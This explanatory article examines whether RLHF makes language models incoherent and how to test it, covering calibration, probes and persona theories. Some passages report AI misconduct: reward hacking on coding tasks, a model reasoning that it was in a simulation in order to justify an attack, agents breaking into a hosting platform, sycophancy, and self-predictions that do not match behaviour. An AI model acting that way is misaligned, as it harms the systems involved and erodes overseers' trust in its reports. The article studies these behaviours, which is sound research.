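# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make language models internally incoherent, and how to test for it

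## RLHF and the three ways to read what a model believes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is still a standard part of building chat assistants. Some researchers and commentators claim that RLHF makes a model contradict itself, either because its answers express one thing while its internal activations encode another, or because its descriptions of itself do not match its behaviour.

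Testing that claim requires some knowledge of the training and a way to measure a language model's "beliefs". Here, a belief means the model's degree of support for a statement, between 0 and 1, as measured by a fixed procedure. This definition doesn't assume that the model has a mind. At least three procedures can measure belief in this sense, and they may give different numbers for the same statement.

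### The training pipeline

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. For a text of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, it is

$$P(abc) = P(a)\cdot P(b \mid a)\cdot P(c \mid ab)$$

where $P(b \mid a)$ is the probability of $b$ once $a$ has come. Each further token adds one more factor. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Matching the frequencies in the text gives the best score. If a certain context continues with "Paris" seven times out of ten, the ideal prediction for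 "Paris" is 0.7.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as though the text were a quiz sheet.

A base model learns how often claims appear in text, which can differ from how likely they are to be true. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer may want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but does not want the model to assert it in half of its answers. Post-training is everything a developer does after pretraining to turn a model that reproduces the frequencies of its training text into one that answers the way the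 developer wants.

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and continues training with the same next-token loss, but computes it only on the answer's tokens. A fixed template marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that most later work follows, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for this stage. According to Lambert, open recipes have since grown to around a million examples, most of them generated by other models.

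Writing a model answer takes skill and time, while choosing the better of two answers is often easier. The next stage exploits this. The fine-tuned model generates several answers to the same prompt, people rank them, and each ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser. The developer then trains a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that returns a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, connects rewards to choices:

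$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If one answer has reward 2.0 and the other 0.9, the difference of 1.1 gives a probability of 0.75 that a person picks the first. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, so a reward has meaning only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. Ouyang and colleagues did this with comparisons on 33,000 prompts.

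In the last stage the language model generates answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The developer does not maximise the reward alone. The objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

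The symbol $\pi$ denotes the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from which this stage started. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that the model in training now generates, and it grows as the two models diverge. Suppose the starting model gave an answer probability 0.02 and the trained model gives it 0.08. The log ratio is $\log 4$, about 1.39, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers this answer's reward by 0.14 points. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its starting point to increase its reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the model could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

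The reward in this objective applies to a whole answer as a rater would see it, so nothing directly rewards a match between the probability the model gives an answer and the chance that the answer is right. Each prompt also contributes to the average separately, with no term for agreement between answers to different prompts. These omissions don't show that RLHF damages either property, since pretraining has no explicit term for agreement across prompts either, but the only part of the objective that helps preserve them is the pull toward the starting model.

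Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. Working back from the exact solution of the objective above, they express the reward through the language model itself, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for that pair is

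$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss falls when the preferred answer's probability, relative to the starting model, grows by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. Because the loss depends only on this comparison, it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability shrinks by a larger factor. RLHF with a reward model and DPO are both forms of preference training, which means training on human or AI comparisons of answers.

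Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses much of the same machinery as RLHF, but its reward doesn't depend on human preferences. Lambert describes it as RLHF with a checking function in place of the reward model. The reward is 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem equals the known result or if a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Developers of models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering rely on it heavily, and many of them drop the penalty for drifting from the starting model, because a correctness check is harder to exploit than a learned reward.

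Most current models have gone through all of these kinds of training, in varying order. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, uses supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then training on checkable tasks. DeepSeek R1 went through large-scale training on checkable tasks, then another round of supervised fine-tuning, then a final stage that mixed checkable tasks with preference rewards. Some 2026 recipes train several specialist models and distil them into one. So a difference between a base model and the released assistant may come from any stage. To attribute it to preference training, a researcher needs checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before and after that stage, which few developers publish.

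### Three readings of one yes/no question

Take the question "Is Lake Baikal deeper than Lake Tanganyika?" The correct answer is yes. The numbers that follow are invented.

**Answer probability** comes straight from the next-token distribution. The researcher asks the question, instructs the model to reply with yes or no, and records the probabilities at the point where the reply would begin. Suppose that "Yes" has probability 0.63 and "No" 0.07, while the remaining 0.30 is spread over other openings such as "Lake" or "It". The usual step is to keep the two answers and rescale them:

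$$\frac{0.63}{0.63 + 0.07} = 0.90$$

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, use a similar reading. They put a statement before the words "This statement is:" and take the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "TRUE" to that of "FALSE". For the Baikal numbers the log ratio is about 2.2, and the logistic function converts it back to 0.90.

The rescaling discards the 0.30. If most of that would have led to a sentence such as "It depends on how one measures depth", then 0.90 overstates how firmly the model leans toward yes. With open-ended questions, the probability can also be split between equivalent answers, such as "1.6 kilometres" and "about 1,600 metres". More basically, this is a probability of words, and after preference training a token can become more likely because raters liked replies that open with it. If a model reasons before answering and its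 written reasoning ends in "so Baikal is deeper", the token "Yes" will then have a probability near 1, whatever doubts came earlier. The researcher can instead draw many complete replies and count the share that end in yes. Token probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

**Stated confidence** is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. For example, after the model answers "Yes", the researcher asks, "How sure are you that this is right, from 0 to 100?" If the model replies "70", the reading is 0.70. This works with any chatbot because it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

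The weakness is that "70" is generated text like any other. The number has its own next-token distribution, so a second attempt might yield 80 or 90. Round numbers are likely because they are common in human writing. Preference training also affects this reading very directly, since raters see how confident a reply sounds and may favour an assured or a modest tone without checking the facts. A lesser problem is that the 70 refers to the answer just given, so if that answer had been "No", the same figure would mean a probability of 0.30 that Baikal is deeper.

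**A probe** bypasses the output. While a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers to recover some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. In the version that Du and colleagues use, the researcher runs many true and many false statements through the model, records the activations at one chosen layer, and averages each group. Subtracting the average for false statements from the average for true ones gives a direction in the space of activations:

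$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

A new statement's score is how far its activations $h$ lie along $d$. To turn scores into probabilities, the researcher fits a scale and an offset on statements whose truth is known. If the statement about Baikal scores 3.2 after this adjustment, the logistic function gives a probability of 0.96.

A probe is useful because its results don't depend on how the model phrases its reply. But the probe may detect a feature that was only correlated with truth in the statements used to train it, and the model may contain information that it doesn't use to produce its answers.

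For the same question, the three readings are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.96. All three favour yes, so comparing only the verdicts would show no conflict, but comparing the degrees would show a gap of 0.26 between the stated confidence and the probe. Whether such a gap is a contradiction depends partly on what a number like 0.70 means on each scale, which can't be determined from a single question.

### Calibration and coherence

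A model is calibrated, on a given reading, if its confidence matches how often it is right: of all the answers to which it gives 0.70, seven in ten are correct. Calibration error is any mismatch between the two. The most common summary of it is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher collects answers to many questions with known solutions, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

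$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. The table shows an invented case with 200 yes/no questions. Confidence starts at 0.5 because it refers to whichever of the two answers the model rates as more likely.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
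|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.75 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 40 | 0.85 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 80 | 0.95 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| All | 200 | 0.82 | 143 | 0.715 | | **ECE = 0.105** |

This model is overconfident. Its average confidence is 82%, but it is right 71.5% of the time. The difference equals the ECE here because no bin is underconfident. When some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, average confidence can match accuracy while the ECE stays well above zero.

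ECE varies with the number and placement of the bins, and bins with few answers are noisy. A model that gave every one of these answers a confidence of 0.715 would have an ECE of zero, even though its confidence would not help a user tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

Coherence is a different property, and checking it requires no knowledge of the right answers. A model is coherent if its own judgements fit together under the rules of logic, probability or consistent preference. The simplest of these rules concerns a statement $A$ and its negation:

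$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$$

Let $A$ be the statement that Baikal is deeper than Tanganyika, with an answer probability of 0.90. The researcher asks in a fresh conversation, "Is it false that Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika?" If "Yes" gets a rescaled probability of 0.25, the sum is 1.15 and the model breaks the rule by 0.15. The two numbers have to come from separate questions because, within a single question, rescaling makes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1 whether or not the model is coherent.

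A model can have either property without the other. One that gave 0.05 to $A$ and 0.95 to its negation would be coherent but badly wrong about the lakes, and if it often made such errors, it would also be miscalibrated. A model can also be calibrated but incoherent. For example, if half of 100 statements are true, a model could give 1 to each true statement, 0 to each false one, and 0.5 to every negation. It would be perfectly calibrated, since half of the negations are true, but its probabilities for each statement and its negation would sum to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1.

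## What the claim of incoherence says and what could mimic it

People who claim that RLHF makes language models incoherent may mean any of four things. Each requires a different comparison, and a model could fail one while passing the rest.

In its simplest form, the claim is that a model's judgements contradict one another. The invented model in the Baikal example did this, since its probabilities for the statement about the lakes and for the statement's negation added up to 1.15. A mismatch between the probability a model gives an answer and the confidence it states also counts, because both come from the model's output.

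The claim may instead be that a model's outputs contradict what its activations encode. For example, the model may answer "No" when asked whether a statement is true, while a probe of its activations gives the statement a 0.96 probability of being true. This mismatch alone shows only that the probe recovers something the answer doesn't reflect. It doesn't establish that the model is lying, though people often describe it that way.

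A model's self-descriptions may also not match its behaviour. For example, a model might say that it always admits when it doesn't recognise a place name, then describe an invented lake in detail. Its statement about itself would be false even if its answers about real lakes were all consistent.

Finally, a model may hold different beliefs in different contexts. It might say that Baikal is deeper when it answers a geography quiz and deny it when it drafts a travel brochure, even though neither prompt contains any information about depth. Its statements may still be consistent within each conversation.

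A model can have one of these four kinds of contradiction without the others. For example, a model that lied about the lakes in every conversation would have consistent outputs that contradicted its activations, and a model with honest and accurate beliefs about geography could still be a poor judge of its own habits. None of the four is evidence against RLHF until a researcher shows that the contradiction is larger after preference training than before it.

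### Which kind of training the arguments blame

Arguments about split or inconsistent AI characters have appeared mostly on forums and lab blogs, and few concern preference training. One early exception was the conjecture that RLHF could leave a model with two competing identities, each with its own beliefs. An identity here means an internal feature that stays active during most of the network's processing, even when the model is writing about something unrelated to itself, such as apple pie. If the network represented both identities in the usual way, as directions in activation space, they would conflict during training and produce incoherent text. Training might then resolve the conflict by spreading one identity across many layers, which would make it hard for researchers to find.

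The conjecture's proposer offered no experiment and acknowledged that the idea might make no mathematical sense. It is also hard to refute, because a probe would probably find only one identity even if the conjecture were true. Testing it would require specifying where the other set of beliefs shows up, for example in answers to a certain kind of prompt.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, describes something close to the opposite. In this account, pretraining teaches a network to imitate many characters, since predicting the next line of a novel or a forum thread requires some model of who is speaking. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines its traits. The account covers post-training as a whole, with no separate prediction about preference training.

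Narrow training can change a model's whole character at once, which is some evidence that post-training doesn't leave behind a jumble of unrelated judgements. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. This broad change didn't occur when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what each example implies about the speaker. Someone who slips flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does it on request is following instructions.

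Marks and colleagues also report plain contradictions. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed the sum in its written reasoning, opened its reply by calling it incorrect, and then apologised and called it correct. They guess that the network has learned that the Assistant is knowledgeable, but also that it answers "No" to very simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. Portraying both traits could produce a contradictory reply.

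The persona selection model can explain almost any contradiction after the fact, but it gives no estimate of how many to expect. For example, if a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better, and Marks and colleagues count neither case against their account. Only text that served some purpose other than portraying the character would count against it.

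It also leaves open whether anything in the network apart from the Assistant has goals of its own. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views. At one end, the network is an agent with alien goals that plays the Assistant. AI researchers call this agent a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. In between, post-training might add a simple router that selects which character to run.

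An example from the same post shows how two versions of the incoherence claim can lead to identical replies. A developer trains a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network can imitate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training could produce an Alice who lies about the Olympics, so that the outputs contradict what the activations encode. It could also make the network switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, in which case neither character lies but the model's beliefs vary by context. A probe for the Olympic results might not distinguish the two cases, since the network has to store what Alice knows in both.

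Two observations in the post make the extreme views harder to hold. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, the model continued it as though it were part of a programming notebook's file, much as a base model might. We would expect a hidden agent with its own aims to leave more trace outside chats. But the Assistant's preferences do sometimes affect text that isn't the Assistant's. The researchers wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and let the model continue the message from where the result would appear. In one case, the task was a problem about dice if the coin landed heads and a plan to poison a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants, it gave substantially more probability to the outcome that led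 to the preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

Nothing in those messages suggests that the coin is biased. Post-training had therefore made a probability depend on what the Assistant prefers, which is a departure from the base model and close to wishful thinking. But the comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show whether preference training was responsible.

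The forum post *RL creates split personas*, a reply to Marks and colleagues, accepts that post-training strengthens the Assistant but argues that enough reinforcement learning makes the character depend on context. It considers reinforcement learning on tasks, such as difficult coding problems, in which a model can earn reward by cheating. Each success at cheating changes the parameters in two ways, toward cheating in general and toward cheating in similar situations. Training on other tasks, where cheating isn't rewarded, weakens or cancels the general change, but part of the situation-specific change remains.

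The post extends this mechanism to beliefs. If breaking into real computer systems is sometimes rewarded during training and never penalised, a model gains nothing from recognising that the internet it is using is real, and training favours the conclusion that this internet is simulated. The model might then judge sensibly when asked whether an environment looks real, but call the same environment a simulation when its task requires an attack. In an example the post takes from Anthropic's report on its hacking incidents, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, on the grounds that it didn't recognise the certificate authorities that secured its connections.

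The post reports no new experiments, and its author describes the framing as far from proven. A model with no split could also behave differently across tasks if it consistently worked out what the grader wants, because graders differ. The author doubts that this explains every case. For example, if a developer trains a model to reply with a single token whenever the word "banana" appears in the prompt, it seems unlikely that the model represents a grader who prefers single-token replies.

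One would also expect the persona selection model to have become a worse guide to behaviour in 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training. Marks and colleagues say they haven't noticed this, but they didn't measure it, and they published before the hacking incidents came to light.

In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues from his own use of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that the part of a model that converses and apologises doesn't control the part that writes code or prose. He thinks the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, fits this pattern. He compares the conversing part to Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who passed on reassurances that he probably believed and learned of the invasion of the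 Soviet Union only hours before it began. A model's promises about its own conduct could likewise be false without any intent to deceive, if the process that generates them has little information about what the rest of the system will do.

The analogy describes how a finished system works, so it could hold whether preference training or some other reinforcement learning produced the division. One limit of the analogy is that a language model can reread code it has just written in the same conversation, whereas Schulenburg couldn't read his government's orders. In the discussion under *RL creates split personas*, one commenter reports that models in the middle of cheating tend to give very honest answers when asked whether they are doing what they should. Another says that a model that acts badly will generally predict that it would act well. Neither presents data, but the two reports are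 compatible, since a model may be able to read its past conduct from the transcript and still be unable to predict how it will act.

### Whether coherence is the right standard

Some researchers doubt that we should expect language models to be coherent. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* quotes Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, who compares a model to a book. If page 5 recommends pizza as the best food and page 17 recommends pasta, he says, it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. The comparison comes from experiments at Anthropic, in which researchers found that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true.

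This gives a reason why contradictions might arise, but separate mechanisms can still agree, just as two unconnected thermometers on the same wall can show the same temperature. How often Claude's mechanisms diverge has to be measured. Readers also expect consistency from some books. A collection of food writing can praise both dishes, but an encyclopedia that gave two different depths for Lake Baikal would contain an error, because its purpose is to inform.

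Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, base their argument on what a model's internal states are for. They argue that a false belief is defective, but imagining something false, such as that one is the head chef of a restaurant, is not. Pretraining adjusts a base model's states to predict text, so a state does its job if it helps with prediction, even if it represents the world wrongly. They conclude that a base model's states generally aren't beliefs and that norms of coherence don't apply to them. Because the training text contradicts itself, a model that reproduces it faithfully should do so too.

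Their conclusion changes once developers tune a model for truthfulness. RLHF can reward true answers, and the states that remain after this training then have truth as part of their function. Logical coherence follows, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true. For degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues rely on a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. It uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared difference between each degree of belief and the statement's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. The theorem shows that if a set of degrees of belief breaks the rules of probability, some set that obeys them scores lower whatever the facts are.

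In the Baikal example, subtracting 0.075 from each of the two probabilities, 0.90 and 0.25, gives 0.825 and 0.175, which add up to 1.

| Degree of belief in $A$ and in not-$A$ | Brier score if $A$ is true | Brier score if $A$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.25 | 0.0725 | 1.3725 |
| 0.825 and 0.175 | 0.0613 | 1.3613 |

The adjusted pair scores better by about 0.011 in both cases, so the adjustment would have improved the model's accuracy without any more information about lakes.

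If Hofweber and colleagues are right, RLHF, which critics blame for incoherence, is also what makes incoherence a fault. Their argument is weakest in claiming that RLHF gives a model's states the function of being true. They acknowledge that human feedback may connect a model only to what raters believe is true, and that raters also reward other qualities, such as helpfulness and concision. If most of the reward in a training run comes from those other qualities, it is doubtful that the model's states acquire that function.

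The Brier comparison still holds despite this objection. Anyone who bases a decision on the two numbers is using a pair that is less accurate than it could be, whether or not the model has beliefs. A researcher can also measure incoherence in a base model to which no norm applies. The dispute about norms therefore affects whether a contradiction counts as a failing, but not whether preference training made it larger.

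To measure a model's degree of belief in a statement, Hofweber and colleagues add up the probabilities of all replies that assent to it and divide by the total for assent and dissent. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible replies, this is the rescaled answer probability. The measure limits what a test can show because, as they point out, it captures revealed belief and fails for a model that has learned to answer contrary to what it believes. Detecting that would require a measure of belief that doesn't depend on the model's text, and they consider it unclear whether one is possible. Probes are an attempt at such a measure, so the claim that outputs contradict activations can be no stronger than the evidence that probes measure belief.

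### Other explanations for an apparent contradiction

When a researcher does find a contradiction, at least five things other than a split in the model's beliefs could have produced it.

Calibration error can mimic incoherence. In the Baikal example, the model's stated confidence was 0.70 and the probe's reading was 0.96. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.70 turn out to be right 95% of the time, this model's 0.70 means nearly the same as the probe's 0.96, and the gap comes from the scale. In that case, the gap should depend on the number the model reports and hardly at all on the subject. A single correction for each reading, fitted on questions with known answers, should close the gap on new questions too. The two readings should also rank statements in the same order. If they rank two statements in opposite orders, this kind of calibration error can't be the whole explanation, because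 rescaling doesn't change the order.

Sampling noise can produce contradictions even when the underlying probabilities are identical. Suppose that a model would answer "yes" with probability 0.8 to each of two paraphrases of a question. A researcher who draws one reply to each will get conflicting answers with probability

$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

so about a third of such pairs would look like contradictions. The disagreement that appears when a researcher repeats the identical question is the noise floor. If noise is the explanation, paraphrases will disagree no more often than repetitions do, and the excess will shrink toward zero as the researcher averages over more replies. Noise of this kind doesn't affect answer probabilities that come directly from the next-token distribution.

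The format of the prompt could also make a model look incoherent. A model may lean toward "No" or toward the first of two options, or it may treat a question without chat formatting as a fragment of some other document, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the poem about cats. A lean toward one answer should push answers in the same direction on unrelated subjects, and it should reverse or disappear when the researcher swaps the labels or asks for a different kind of reply. The contradiction over 3 + 5 = 8 may be an example, since Marks and colleagues attribute it to a strong bias toward "No". If they are right, the same model should be able to complete the sum "3 + 5 =" easily. When wording, role or format changes a model's judgement without any new evidence, this is called frame dependence. It is a defect, but a general lean toward one word is a much smaller one than a second set of beliefs about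 the world.

When a context carries evidence, a coherent model should change its judgement. Suppose a model gives the statement about Baikal a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, and a user who claims to study lakes objects that Tanganyika is deeper. If this objection is four times as likely when the statement is false as when it is true, the odds should fall to 9 to 4, and the probability to 0.69. The two probabilities can differ without incoherence because the second takes the objection into account. If evidence explains the difference, the size of the shift should follow the strength of the evidence. A reliable source should move the model further than an unreliable one, and a remark with no bearing on the lakes shouldn't move it at all. The Mythos 5 episode is difficult to classify because an unfamiliar certificate authority is some evidence of a simulation, but it is unclear whether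 the model would have given it the same weight if its task hadn't depended on the answer. An instruction to play a role should be treated separately because it can change what counts as a correct reply without providing any evidence about the facts.

The last of the five is inheritance from pretraining. Contradictory text could teach a network several, sometimes conflicting, ways to answer the same question before human feedback begins. Hofweber and colleagues summarise a follow-up experiment in which members of the same group trained a language model from scratch on partly synthetic text with a controlled amount of contradiction. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was. Some evidence also suggests that post-training leaves most of a model's internal mechanisms in place. Tools that break a base model's activations into features usually work on the post-trained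 version too, and one study cited by Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case such figures would understate how much is new.

If the contradictions are inherited, the base model should show them on the same questions and to a similar degree. A difference between the base and RLHF models wouldn't rule out inheritance altogether, though, because the base model might have two mechanisms that disagree about a question and nearly always answer through one of them. Preference training could then bring the other into use for some prompts and expose the existing disagreement. In that case, RLHF would be a cause of the contradictory replies without having created either of the conflicting judgements.

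## Measure the calibration error first

Two readings of a model's belief may differ only in scale, so a gap between them is hard to interpret until a researcher knows how well each one is calibrated. The test therefore begins by measuring the calibration error separately for each reading at each checkpoint, using questions whose answers the researcher already knows. Holding back some of these questions is useful because a correction fitted to one set needs checking on another.

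The shape of the error matters as well as its size, because it determines whether a single correction can exactly reverse how preference training distorted the probabilities. The training objective can produce both distortions that such a correction reverses and distortions that it doesn't.

### The distribution that the objective favours

For one prompt $x$, we can write the RLHF objective, the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model, as a single average over the answers that the model in training generates:

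$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Now take each answer's starting probability, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by the total $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to 1. This defines a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. When we put this into the average, the starting probabilities cancel and the objective becomes

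$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y \mid x)\big)$$

Training can't change $Z(x)$, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$, the starting distribution times $e^{r/\beta}$. For any two answers, the odds change by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

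If one answer's reward is higher by $\beta$, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.72. DPO's loss is derived from this solution, so it has the same optimum. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the formula describes the direction in which training shifts the odds but not the exact result.

### A distortion that temperature reverses

Suppose the reward is higher for text that was already more probable, perhaps because raters like familiar wording. If the reward is $1.5\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, then $e^{r/\beta}$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1.5}$, and the optimum is the starting distribution raised to the power 2.5 and rescaled. The probability of a yes/no answer moves from 0.60 to 0.73, from 0.70 to 0.89, or from 0.90 to 0.996. If the starting model was calibrated, the trained model is overconfident but still ranks the answers in the same order.

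A sampling temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. Setting $T = 2.5$ undoes the exponent and restores 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. The reversal is exact for one-token answers but only approximate for longer ones, because temperature acts on each token separately, which isn't the same as raising the probability of the whole answer to a power.

Sharpening of this kind can make a coherent model look incoherent. Suppose the starting model gives each of three lakes a 1/3 probability of being the deepest, and a researcher asks about each lake in a separate yes/no question. After sharpening, each "yes" has a probability of 0.15, so the three add up to 0.45 instead of 1. A researcher who tested coherence first would record a serious violation, even though the model's beliefs were consistent before sharpening and a single temperature would make them consistent again.

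### A distortion that no temperature reverses

Now suppose that the reward includes a bonus of $\beta$ for agreeing with the user. The starting model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60, which is odds of 1.5. If the user suggests yes, the odds become $1.5 \times 2.72 = 4.08$, for a probability of 0.80. If the user suggests no, they become $1.5 / 2.72 = 0.55$, for a probability of 0.36. The model's more likely answer to the same question therefore depends on which answer the user suggests.

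Changing the temperature can't make the two probabilities equal. It divides the log odds by $T$, which pulls both probabilities toward one half but never moves either across it. At a temperature of 2.5, the pair becomes 0.64 and 0.44. An exact correction would divide the odds by 2.72 when the user suggests yes and multiply them by 2.72 when the user suggests no, which requires knowing what the user suggested.

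Whether this split is an error depends on how much evidence the user's remark provides. If users are right often enough, shifting the odds by a factor of 2.72 is a reasonable response. To rule that out, the prompt can state that the user is guessing at random. The measurement also has to include prompts in which the user gives an opinion. When the user gives none, neither answer earns the bonus and the probability stays at 0.60, so a model with this fault could look perfectly calibrated on an ordinary quiz.

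The worry about the agreement bonus has empirical support. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier research that links RLHF to more sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

### Inconsistent annotators

The people who supply the feedback are a third possible source of distortion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale for annotators who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, about 20% of the near-identical pairs rated by the same person received scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

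In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. Among pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical wording.

The effect on a trained model depends on whether these inconsistencies are random. Suppose people would choose the better of two answers 75% of the time, but in a fifth of comparisons they pick at random. The observed rate falls to $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.70$, and the difference in reward that the Bradley-Terry formula infers from it falls from 1.10 to 0.85. Random choices therefore shrink the differences in reward and weaken the training, but they don't train the model to answer the same question in two ways.

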